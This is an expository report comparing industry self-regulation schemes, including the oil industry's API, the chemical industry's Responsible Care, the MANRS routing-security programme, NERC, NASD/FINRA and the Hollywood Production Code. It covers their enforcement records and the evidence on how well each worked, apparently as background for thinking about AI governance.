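In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The national commission that investigated wanted the oil industry to create its own version of INPO, but insisted that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, should not run it.

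API had the technical knowledge and already wrote drilling standards, many of which the Department of the Interior had turned into regulations. But API was also the industry's chief lobbyist, and *Changing Business as Usual* describes how it regularly resisted safety rules that might raise costs. For years it opposed requiring every offshore operator to have a complete safety management system, although many of the same companies already worked under such rules in the North Sea. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times higher in US waters than in European ones.

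API both lobbied for the industry and set its standards, and the lobbying affected the standards. One industry representative told the commission that the standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet. The government copied API's standards, so a weak standard could become a weak regulation. The commission also doubted that a body that works by consensus could force its members to change. INPO has less of a conflict between the two roles because the nuclear industry lobbies through a separate organisation, the Nuclear Energy Institute.

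API rejected the criticism of the industry. Its director for exploration and production said a single incident should not cast doubt on the whole industry, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. That was a weak reply, because the commission had listed 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009.

The commission admitted that even an independent institute would have a harder job than INPO. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while drilling rigs move between wells with different geology. Oil companies also vary more in size. They would worry about inspectors from rival firms seeing their technology, and would want assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.

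The government controls the seabed where the companies drill, and the commission pointed out that it could make membership of a safety institute a condition of access. The commission also suggested that companies report their audit scores to their boards and insurers. In 2011 the industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety, but made it part of API.

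## Codes of conduct without penalties

A nuclear operator that ignores INPO's inspectors has to answer to its insurer and the NRC. In 1989 US chemical companies adopted a code of conduct, Responsible Care, that no insurer or regulator enforced. The two main studies of its effect on pollution found no sign that it helped. A code for Internet networks has equally weak penalties, yet its members keep most of their promises. How well such codes work seems to depend largely on whether complying benefits the member itself or only other people.

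### How Responsible Care worked

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Polls showed that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

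The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose roughly 180 members made most of the country's chemicals, responded with Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt the programme, which consisted of ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices for matters such as preventing pollution, planning for emergencies and helping customers handle chemicals safely.

The codes required companies to follow certain practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox point out that a firm could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A CMA board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The CMA's stated policy was to expel companies that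 persistently broke the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

In terms of the compliance condition, S was zero and V was hardly at risk, so a firm that cared only about money would have ignored any part of the code that cost more than it saved. But the code might still have worked, because the CMA held thousands of meetings a year at which good performers could embarrass bad ones and explain how they had cut their own waste. King and Lenox tested whether this was enough.

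### Members' emissions from 1987 to 1996

Large US plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used ten years of these reports from 3,606 plants, which belonged to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. To compare members' plants with plants of similar size that made similar products, they predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, then scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

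Members' scores improved by 0.045 less each year than those of non-members. The gap was statistically significant but small, since yearly changes in a firm's score typically varied by about 0.4.

This comparison doesn't remove self-selection, because firms that joined may have differed from the others in ways the data missed. King and Lenox therefore also compared each firm with itself over time. The gap was larger, at 0.070, but so much less certain that they could no longer rule out chance. This estimate relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They called the finding of slower improvement "weakly supported", but were more confident that the programme had not made its members improve faster.

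King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1990, non-members' yearly reductions in total emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points, while members' sped up by about 2. This difference remained significant when they compared each firm with itself over time, so it is better evidence than the first result. Campaigners may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme. If so, Responsible Care may have reduced pollution by exposing non-members to this pressure rather than by restraining members.

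The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions while falling behind its competitors.

### Who joined

King and Lenox also found that members were dirtier to begin with. In 1990 a company was more likely to belong if it polluted more than others of its size and type, or worked in a dirtier branch of the industry. Members were also larger, better known and more specialised in chemicals.

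Adverse selection would produce this pattern, because companies that campaigners and regulators already watch gain the most from being seen to behave well. King and Lenox describe the programme as a possible "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to identify the worst company when all have signed the same code.

But the figures for 1990 can't show that the code's leniency attracted anyone, because those firms were already in the CMA when it made the code compulsory. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, and they were also dirtier than the firms that stayed out, but the relationship was about half as strong and barely significant. The companies that left were dirtier than non-members too. King and Lenox saw no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations. Members may also have looked dirtier partly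 because they reported their emissions more carefully.

A credible threat of expulsion should discourage heavy polluters from joining an association. A company that expects to be expelled would benefit from membership only briefly, and the publicity might leave it worse off than if it had never joined. Lenox and Jennifer Nash examined this in 2003 by comparing the membership of four trade associations' environmental programmes, and their results suggested that a credible threat does deter the worst polluters. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) draws on this work. However, four programmes in different industries is a small sample, and the cause could run the other way, since an association whose members are already clean risks little by threatening to expel heavy polluters.

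Associations have good reason to avoid that threat, because a company can leave and still benefit from their lobbying. In a separate comparison of trade association codes, Nash found that codes had emerged in industries the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy, where the association presumably had more to fear from doing nothing.

### A larger estimate of the harm

Self-selection can bias a comparison in either direction. It probably made the airline audits look more effective than they were. But if firms joined Responsible Care because they were struggling to clean up and wanted help, members would look worse than non-members even if the programme helped them.

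Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this problem with data on 3,278 plants and their 1,759 parent firms from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, here facts that make a firm more likely to join but should not directly affect pollution at the plant under study.

To predict whether a plant's firm would join Responsible Care, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the characteristics of the firm's other plants if it had several. An earlier draft of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives a hypothetical example in which local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care would then take less extra work, so Dow would be more likely to join and bring its Louisiana plant into the programme, although nothing had changed in Louisiana. For the full sample, including single-plant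 firms, they used whether the firm had belonged to the CMA before Responsible Care existed and how common participation was in its branch of the industry.

The study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to equivalent plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution fell by 4 percent a year across the whole sample, so the difference was equal to about four years of that decline. Members' emissions may still have been falling, since a plant could cut its pollution every year and still emit 16 percent more than it would have outside the programme.

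The result depends on whether the instruments are valid. The method would make Responsible Care look better than it was if Dow's engineers in Louisiana learned from the New Jersey clean-up, and worse if Dow neglected Louisiana to clean up New Jersey. The other instruments have a similar weakness, because a firm that joined a lobbying group before 1989 may also have differed from its rivals in its attitude to pollution.

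The size of the estimate also changed between versions. The draft, which covered 2,735 plants, found an increase of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution per employee, but only in some of its calculations. Neither version found that members, on average, cut their pollution more than comparable plants. That conclusion deserves more confidence than the 16 percent figure.

A harmful effect is surprising for a code that required so little. One plausible explanation is that membership reassured the campaigners and inspectors a heavily polluting company had worried about before joining, so the company could spend less on pollution control.

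### Why accidents were different

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable conclusion about safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same years and found that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants. They again used instruments to correct for self-selection, this time based on regulatory pressure over pollution, which should affect whether a firm joins but not whether its plants have accidents.

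Companies had more to gain from preventing accidents than from reducing pollution. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and stops its production, while much of the harm from legal emissions falls on its neighbours. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* puts the US chemical industry's losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. For many safety measures, G in the compliance condition was probably negative, so a company that learned about them from another member had reason to adopt them without any threat.

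### Outside certification

King and Lenox concluded that a code like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own, may need penalties from "informed outsiders", such as regulators or independent certifiers. They could study the industry only because the law required companies to publish their emissions. Few industries produce such data, and AI developers have mostly provided none with their voluntary pledges.

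The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, was already changing the programme. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its representative, Yosie, responded to the criticism by pointing out that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a compulsory security programme included third-party verification. In 2005 the council began requiring independent auditors to certify every member. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's work with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

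It is less clear whether certification changed how members' plants performed. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares accidents at members' plants with those at similar plants outside the programme, before and after the certification requirement, using data on 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010. The design is sensible, but the management system and the security programme arrived only a few years before certification, so their effects are hard to separate from the auditors'. Auditors who certify a management system mainly check that a company has suitable procedures and follows them, so a company can pass without reducing its emissions by any particular amount.

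The American Chemistry Council's *Protecting the Environment* reports that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants fell by 6 percent from 2017 to 2023, or about 1 percent a year. A figure for members alone can't show what the programme contributed, as the 1990s demonstrated.

Research on voluntary pollution programmes in general is just as divided. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite studies that found such programmes quite effective and others that found them useless or even harmful. The unfavourable results for Responsible Care come from the years before certification, so they are much stronger evidence against a code that nobody checks than against the present one.

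### False routes on the Internet

The Internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, and each announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. The neighbours pass these announcements on, so that data can travel across the world. The protocol they use, the Border Gateway Protocol, has no built-in way to check whether an announcement is true.

In a route hijack, a network announces a false route to somebody else's addresses and attracts the traffic meant for them. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom accidentally made YouTube unreachable for much of the world for about two hours, when a route it had announced to block the site inside Pakistan spread to other networks. Criminals have also hijacked routes to steal cryptocurrency.

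A provider has a weak incentive to stop hijacks because, as *Mind Your MANRS* points out, the harm more often falls on its customers. MANRS, which network operators launched in 2014, is meant to overcome this problem. An ordinary Internet provider that joins makes three compulsory promises:

- to check its customers' announcements and block incorrect ones
- to keep its contact details up to date, so that other operators can reach it in an emergency
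- to register the routes it intends to announce in a public database, so that others can check them

MANRS also recommends that providers block traffic with forged sender addresses, which attackers use to overwhelm websites. It requires this of cloud companies and of content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their users.

### How well members keep their promises

Members do best at registering their routes. In May 2022, 810 of the 849 provider networks in the scheme met the standard of having at least 90 percent of their announcements match a public record. Non-members also did well, with 87 percent of their address space meeting the requirement, compared with about 98 percent of members'. The gap was wider for a newer, more secure kind of record that uses cryptographic signatures. These records covered 58 percent of members' address space and 30 percent of non-members'.

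Filtering customers' routes is harder, and the overall compliance rate of 83 percent is flattering. Nearly half the networks behind it passed on no customer routes, so they could not fail. Without them, the rate falls to 69 percent, and it depends heavily on size:

| Size of member network | Networks that passed on customers' routes | Passed on no incorrect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 2 customer networks) | 104 | 101 |
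| Medium (3 to 180) | 307 | 200 |
| Large (over 180) | 24 | 0 |

The test is strict because a single incorrect route counts as a failure. Only 2.5 percent of the customer routes that the median large member passed on were incorrect. No large member exceeded 15 percent, while the worst large non-member reached 41 percent.

Members' better record on registration fits the pattern in the chemical industry. A network that registers its routes protects its own addresses, because other networks can then recognise false claims to them. Filtering mainly protects other networks, and the operator has to spend time sorting out customers' mistakes. Two operators told the researchers that complicated business relationships and outdated equipment made the requirements hard to meet.

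MANRS recommends that ordinary providers block traffic with forged sender addresses but does not require it, and members have a poor record of doing so. *Mind Your MANRS* cites a 2019 study that found no evidence that members were more likely than others to block this traffic. *Martians Among Us* (2025) also suggests a poor record. It identified 6,922 networks that carried data in 2023 from addresses that should never appear on the public Internet. Of these networks, 359 belonged to MANRS, and at least 124 of those were known not to follow the recommendation.

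Unlike Responsible Care, MANRS guards against adverse selection by checking applicants, so a careless network must improve before it can use the MANRS name.

A company can choose which of its networks to enrol, which leaves a loophole. In 2022, 117 member organisations announced some of their addresses from networks outside the scheme, and 8 announced all of their addresses that way. They weren't necessarily hiding anything. When the researchers examined six organisations that had broken the rules, most of the unenrolled networks at four of them complied fully.

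### What happens to members that fall short

For a long time, members that broke the MANRS rules faced very few consequences. The Internet Society, a non-profit that ran MANRS until 2024, sent members private monthly reports and declined to name violators. Over three months in 2022, 35 provider networks failed the registration requirement in every weekly snapshot researchers took.

The researchers then contacted the six organisations they had studied. Five replied, and two of them found the cause and fixed it. Three of the five said they read the monthly reports but needed more practical information, while the people who answered for the other two didn't know the reports existed. For some members, then, the problem was neglect, and a specific complaint from an outsider was enough to correct it.

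MANRS has stronger powers on paper. Its steering committee's duties include recommending that members be suspended or removed (Robachevsky, 2022). But in the same year, Gallo (2022) listed how to treat members that miss the criteria as still undecided.

By June 2026 the scheme had more than 1,300 participants, although monthly growth had flattened, according to MANRS (2026). Its new manager, the Global Cyber Alliance, had rebuilt the public monitoring site, where visitors can look up individual networks, and added automatic checks for applicants. In a survey that year, members asked for clearer rules and stronger auditing rather than tougher requirements. Only 38 people answered, most of whom worked for network operators, according to MANRS's *Community Survey Results*. A working group of more than 20 experts began revising the operators' rules, with a draft due by the end of September.

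The MANRS survey also included a question about what should happen to participants that don't comply. One option was to let them either leave voluntarily or stay on the list and risk bad publicity.

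## Industry bodies given force by law

A network operator that dislikes the MANRS rules can leave the scheme and go on carrying traffic, but federal law requires US power companies and stockbrokers to follow rules written by bodies from their own industries. The law also allows those bodies to impose fines. A government agency approves the rules and can overturn the fines.

This is delegated authority, in which the state lends a private body some of its power and supervises how the body uses it. Purely private authority comes only from agreement among members. In the compliance condition, delegation raises S, because a member can't escape future fines by resigning, and V, because leaving means giving up the business. It also binds firms that would otherwise stay outside the body. But it doesn't necessarily raise p, the chance of detection. In the early 1990s, the brokers' own regulator did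 little to look for violations.

### Voluntary rules for the power grid

When a power line fails, its load shifts at once to other lines, which may overload and fail too. A mistake in one company's control room can therefore cut off another company's customers. In November 1965, one badly set relay in Ontario started a failure that left about 30 million people without power. The utilities responded in 1968 by founding the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC), a forum of grid operators that wrote common operating rules. It was later renamed the North American Electric Reliability Council.

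NERC's rules were voluntary, and this worked tolerably well for a long time because most utilities were regional monopolies that could pass the cost of precautions on to their customers. In the 1990s the government opened wholesale electricity to competition, and a utility that spent money on training or tree-trimming now had rivals that might not. NERC concluded that voluntary compliance would not last and began asking Congress for legal powers in the late 1990s, but the bills to grant them failed.

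On 14 August 2003, the control-room alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without the operators noticing. Over the next hour and a half, three of its high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. The overload began to spread shortly after 4 p.m. and crossed the region within minutes. The blackout left up to 50 million people in eight states and Ontario without electricity, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The August 14, 2003 Blackout One Year Later*.

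The Washington Times (2004) reported that a US-Canadian task force linked at least seven violations of NERC's rules to the blackout. For example, FirstEnergy had not returned its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing a major line, and had not properly warned its neighbours. Investigators said that shutting off 200 megawatts of load an hour earlier, about a third of one percent of what the region eventually lost, might have contained the problem. FirstEnergy would have had to cut off some of its own customers, mostly for the benefit of other companies' customers, but its operators never considered this because they didn't know they were in trouble.

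The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004), so the industry had been warned. The task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) made 46 recommendations and put compulsory compliance, with substantial penalties, first. It also recommended that NERC's funding not depend on the companies it oversaw.

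### How a grid standard becomes law

In the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC, and in March 2007 it approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted. The approved standards became enforceable that June. Much of their content came from the old voluntary rules.

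The industry still writes the text. Anyone can request a new standard, and a drafting team of specialists prepares it and publishes it for comment. Companies and other interested parties then vote in ten segments, which include transmission owners, small electricity users and regulators. To pass, the standard needs two-thirds of the vote, weighted by segment, and at least 75 percent of those registered for the ballot must take part. NERC's independent trustees then adopt the standard and send it to FERC.

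FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to address a particular subject, but it can't write the text itself. Companies could therefore block a standard that FERC had asked for by voting down every draft. To prevent this, NERC has a special procedure that lets its trustees step in when the voters fail to approve a standard that FERC requires. The trustees first used it in August 2024, over a rule on how solar and wind plants must behave during a disturbance, and the voters approved a revised draft within weeks.

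NERC delegates most enforcement to six regional bodies, which audit companies and investigate violations. Companies report many of the violations themselves, partly because self-reporting lowers the penalty. The 2005 act allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and the ceiling has since risen with inflation. NERC must file each penalty with FERC, which can change it or set it aside.

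In 2019 NERC imposed a $10 million penalty, then its largest, for 127 violations of its security standards. NERC withheld the company's name, but journalists identified it as Duke Energy. Most cases are much smaller. In the first years of enforcement, NERC put trivial paperwork errors through the same procedure as dangerous violations and built up a backlog of thousands of cases. In 2012 FERC therefore let it close minor cases without a fine.

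### Whether compulsory grid standards worked

North America has not had another blackout as large as the one in 2003. This is weak evidence that making the rules mandatory helped, because such failures were rare under the voluntary rules too. Utilities also bought better monitoring equipment after 2003 and would probably have bought some of it without a law.

Compulsory rules did not prevent a large failure in September 2011, when a power line shut down in Arizona and about 2.7 million customers lost power there and in southern California and Mexico. Federal investigators again found that operators could not see what was happening on neighbouring systems. WECC, the regional body that enforced NERC's standards in the West, was one of the organisations at fault. It also ran the control centre that was supposed to monitor the whole western grid. WECC agreed to a $16 million penalty in 2015,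 after a separate company had taken over the control centre.

Cold weather rules allow a better comparison, because NERC first tried a voluntary guideline and then a compulsory standard. In February 2011, power plants in Texas froze and the grid operator had to impose rolling blackouts. Investigators recommended that plants prepare for winter, and NERC published voluntary guidance. Ten years later, plants froze again in a harsher storm. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths.

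NERC's first compulsory cold-weather standards took effect in April 2023, after the voluntary guideline had failed. When severe cold returned in January 2024, grid operators did not have to cut customers off. But the cold in Texas was less extreme than in 2021, and the state had passed its own winter-preparation law, so it is hard to say how much NERC's standards contributed.

### Brokers and the Maloney Act

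Private regulation of American finance is older than the federal securities laws. In *Kim v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia traces it to the Philadelphia merchants who formed a stock exchange in 1790. Exchanges could discipline their own members, but many brokers traded directly with one another and belonged to no exchange. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed these brokers to form associations and register them with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The only general association to register was the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), in 1939.

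At first a broker could legally stay out of the association. The act discouraged this by letting the association forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. A broker that paid the same price for shares as the public could hardly compete. The SEC later supervised the remaining outsiders directly, until Congress required them to join in 1983. In 2007 NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

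*Black v. SEC* (2026), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, describes how FINRA disciplines its members. FINRA must bring specific charges and give the member a chance to answer them before a three-person panel. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, and this appeal normally suspends the penalty. The member can then appeal to the SEC and, after that, to a federal appeals court. The penalty applies during the SEC's review unless the SEC suspends it.

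The SEC's review can change the result but can take years. FINRA charged a North Carolina broker, Frank Black, in 2015 and barred him for life. He appealed to the SEC in May 2019, and the SEC took more than four and a half years to set the bar aside, partly because FINRA handed over evidence late. In June 2025, FINRA dropped the remaining charges that the SEC had sent back.

### When the regulator protected its members

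NASD also owned Nasdaq, then the country's second-largest stock market. Dealers called market makers ran the trading there. They quoted a price for buying shares and a higher price for selling them, and kept the difference, known as the spread.

Shares then traded in eighths of a dollar, so the narrowest normal spread was 12.5 cents. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz pointed out that dealers in many of the biggest Nasdaq shares almost never quoted odd eighths. If every dealer quotes only even eighths, the spread can't fall below 25 cents. An investor who buys and sells 1,000 shares then pays $250 in spread instead of $125.

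The SEC reported in 1996 that NASD knew of facts pointing to this convention by 1990 but failed to conduct an appropriate inquiry. The SEC also found that the convention did not result from natural economic forces, and that NASD had not vigorously enforced its rules on honouring quoted prices and reporting trades. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The SEC Charged That the NASD*, NASD had ignored hundreds of formal complaints about dealers who refused to trade at their published prices.

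NASD also used its disciplinary proceedings to harass dealers who offered customers better prices. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq* names All-Tech Securities among the small firms that had complained of retaliation. Compulsory membership made this worse, because a firm could not escape the harassment by resigning. The law let NASD impose large penalties, but the dealers who profited from the wide spreads had little to fear because their chance of being penalized was close to zero.

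NASD settled with the SEC and agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on enforcement. It also had to build a computerised audit trail of each order, so that its staff would no longer have to rely on dealers' reports. It moved regulation into a separate subsidiary in 1996 and later sold Nasdaq. New SEC rules forced dealers to display customers' orders when these offered a better price, and spreads narrowed considerably. The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit by investors.

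Separating the market from its regulator created a different problem because each now depended on the other for information. In 2005 the SEC criticised Nasdaq for failing to pass on what its staff had observed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which discusses a proposed AI standards body modelled on FINRA, notes that FINRA now requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board.

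### FINRA's fines and expulsions

FINRA expels very few firms, but bars many individuals. These are FINRA's own figures:

| Year | Firms expelled | Individuals barred | Fines and disgorgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 246 | $60.7 million |
| 2021 | 1 | 269 | $97.9 million |
| 2022 | 7 | 227 | $64.4 million |
| 2023 | 5 | 178 | $103.2 million |
| 2024 | 4 | 182 | $75.6 million |

FINRA has roughly 3,300 member firms and expelled about one in 800 of them in 2024. The firms it expels tend to be small, and it usually fines large ones instead. FINRA's *News Releases & Statements* lists a $20 million fine on UBS Financial Services for violating anti-money-laundering rules. Expelling a broker of that size would force many customers to find another. Barring an individual harms far fewer bystanders, which probably helps explain why FINRA imposed 1,102 bars in these five years and only 19 expulsions.

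FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines and $3.4 million in disgorgement in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* puts restitution at about $15 million. The total of about $93 million is well below the $154 million a law firm counted for the same year, so the two tallies must cover different things.

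A regulator that keeps its fines has a reason to impose more of them. To limit this incentive, FINRA draws up its operating budget as if it would collect no fines, and it approves any spending of fine money separately. This reduces the incentive but does not remove it, because FINRA still spends the fines. The 2025 fines covered all but $10.7 million of the $84.9 million cost of projects that included software for examiners and staff training.

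### Alpine's challenge to expulsion

Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City firm, processes trades in the shares of very small companies. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that it had misused customers' funds, traded without authorisation and charged unfair prices. The panel ordered the firm expelled and told it to stop the misconduct. Alpine appealed within FINRA, which put the expulsion on hold.

A year later FINRA brought an expedited proceeding against Alpine, in which an expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. FINRA accused Alpine of more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop and of taking over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine had already sued, arguing that FINRA's powers violated the Constitution.

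On 22 November 2024, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) explains that the court considered the harm from expulsion irreparable, because a later win at the SEC would do little for a firm that had already lost its business. The judges also thought Alpine likely to succeed in arguing that a private body can't make such a decision without government supervision. They agreed on this narrow result but split two to one on FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024). The dissenting judge would have gone further against FINRA.

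The ruling was preliminary and left FINRA free to investigate, hold hearings and impose fines. FINRA changed its rules so that expedited expulsions must wait for SEC review. In March 2025 its appeal body upheld Alpine's expulsion in the original case and ordered the firm to pay customers over $802,000. A lawyer for Alpine said in ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Orders Firm Expelled After Chief Justice Denies Emergency Claim* (2025) that this expulsion too would take effect only if the SEC upheld it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's wider challenge.

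The case went back to trial judge Beryl Howell, who dismissed it on 23 April 2026. She rejected seven of Alpine's eight claims and held that the last, about the right to a jury, belonged in an appeal court. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes her reasoning that FINRA "does not outlaw certain individuals or entities" from the market. The SEC does that, and FINRA only recommends it. She also noted that the SEC can rewrite any FINRA rule, which is more control than FERC has over NERC's standards.

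A lawyer for other brokers called the SEC's review "symbolic at best" because the SEC works from a record that FINRA has compiled. The SEC did overturn Black's bar, which is evidence against this, but he spent years out of the industry waiting. Alpine said it would appeal. In October 2026 another broker took the constitutional argument to the Supreme Court, asking it to consider whether FINRA can impose fines through its own hearings (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

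### What a private copy of FINRA would lack

*Between Contract and Command*, a law review article, distinguishes the authority that brokers accept when they apply to join FINRA from the quasi-governmental power it uses to expel them from the industry. A group of companies could create the first kind of authority by contract, but not the power to expel a member from the industry.

| What FINRA can do | Where the power comes from | What a private agreement could do |
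|---|---|---|
| Cover the whole industry | Statute requires brokers to join | Bind only companies that sign |
| Punish breaches of federal securities law | Statute | Punish breaches of its own rules |
| Shut a firm or person out of the industry | Statute, with SEC review | End membership and its benefits |
| Inspect records and question staff | Statute and membership rules | The same, if members agree to it |
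| Fine members | Statute and membership rules | Charge what a court will enforce as a contract |

A private consortium would also lack some of FINRA's legal protection. Courts generally don't let members sue FINRA for damages over its disciplinary decisions, because the law gave it that job. A company expelled by a private consortium could sue for breach of contract and might also bring an antitrust claim.

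A company can sometimes be unable to leave a private body even without a statute of this kind, as INPO's members are because of their insurer and the NRC's licensing rules. But this works only if a third party already controls something the company needs to stay in business.

A private agreement might give a consortium more power to collect fines than FINRA has. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled in *Fiero v. FINRA* that FINRA could not sue to collect its fines, because Congress had not given it that power. FINRA can keep out a broker who hasn't paid, but that gives someone who never intends to come back no reason to pay. A consortium with a clear contract could sue a former member for the money, unless the court struck the charge down as a penalty.

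## Industry agreements on what may be released: films and synthetic DNA

In 1934, Hollywood's studios agreed that any member of their trade association that released a film without the association's approval would owe a $25,000 fine. The agreement controlled most of what Americans saw at the cinema for about twenty years, until outsiders showed that they could make money without the association's approval. Companies that make synthetic DNA have had an agreement since 2009 under which members refuse dangerous orders. It has lasted, but it doesn't cover the whole market.

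### The Production Code

In 1915 the US Supreme Court ruled that films had no protection as free speech. States and cities could therefore censor them, and a studio might have to cut the same film differently for each. The studios founded the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America in 1922, partly to head off more censorship, and adopted the Production Code in 1930. The Code restricted sex, profanity, drugs and sympathetic treatment of crime, and banned romances between black and white characters.

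For four years after adopting the Production Code, the studios often ignored it. A studio could appeal a reviewer's objection to a jury of producers from other studios, who had reason to rule in its favour because they might soon bring appeals of their own. Ticket sales were also falling in the Depression, and scandalous films sold well.

This changed in 1934, after Catholic bishops set up the Legion of Decency, whose followers pledged to stay away from films it considered indecent. The United States had about 20 million Catholics, so the studios took the threat of a boycott seriously. Their association created the Production Code Administration under Joseph Breen, abolished the producers' jury and introduced the fine.

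A studio now sent Breen's office each script before filming. His staff replied with a list of lines and scenes to change, and the two sides bargained. The staff then watched the finished film and, if it satisfied them, issued a numbered certificate, the seal. They reviewed the script first because rewriting a scene costs much less than filming it again. A studio could still appeal, but only to the association's board in New York.

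The fine was a minor deterrent, since a major film often cost several hundred thousand dollars to make. The studios' ownership of cinemas mattered much more. Paramount, Warner Bros., RKO, Twentieth Century-Fox and Loew's, which owned MGM, all had cinema chains and agreed not to show films without a seal. In 1945 they had a stake in only about 17 percent of the country's cinemas, but these included at least 70 percent of the first-run cinemas in cities of more than 100,000 people, where new films opened and earned much of their money.

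An independent producer could legally make any film he liked, but without a seal he had to open it in small cinemas. In the compliance condition, V was access to the country's best screens. Violations were certain to be detected, because a film has to be shown publicly to make money.

### How the studios lost the cinemas

The government sued the studios over competition, not the Code, accusing them of fixing ticket prices and using their cinemas to shut out rivals. In *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948), the Supreme Court condemned several of their practices, including block booking, in which a cinema had to rent a whole package of films to get the one it wanted. The Court sent the question of whether the studios could keep their cinemas back to the trial court. Paramount and RKO agreed to give theirs up, and the other three studios that owned cinemas later had to do the same. Most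 of the chains had separated from their studios by mid-1953.

An independent chain had little reason to protect the studios' Code by turning away a popular film. Cinemas also needed films more than before, because television was taking their audience.

Otto Preminger's romantic comedy *The Moon Is Blue* tested the seal system. In the film, a young woman talks frankly about her virginity. Breen refused it a seal because it treated seduction lightly. Preminger had produced the film independently and would not change it. His distributor, United Artists, owned no cinemas and released it without a seal in the summer of 1953. The Legion of Decency condemned the film, and censors in Kansas, Maryland and Ohio banned it.

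*The Moon Is Blue* cost $400,000 and brought in $3.5 million in rentals, the distributor's share of ticket sales, in the United States and Canada. A $25,000 fine would have been less than 1 percent of that. The dispute helped publicize the film, so the next one released without a seal might not do as well. But other distributors had seen that a film could make money without either the seal or the Legion's approval.

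Other factors besides the Paramount decision contributed to the Code's decline. The studios' control had never been complete. In 1946 the association withdrew its seal from Howard Hughes's western *The Outlaw* over the film's advertising, but it still drew large crowds. In 1952 the Supreme Court reversed its earlier position and extended free speech protection to films. This weakened the state censors and therefore the studios' original reason for having a Code.

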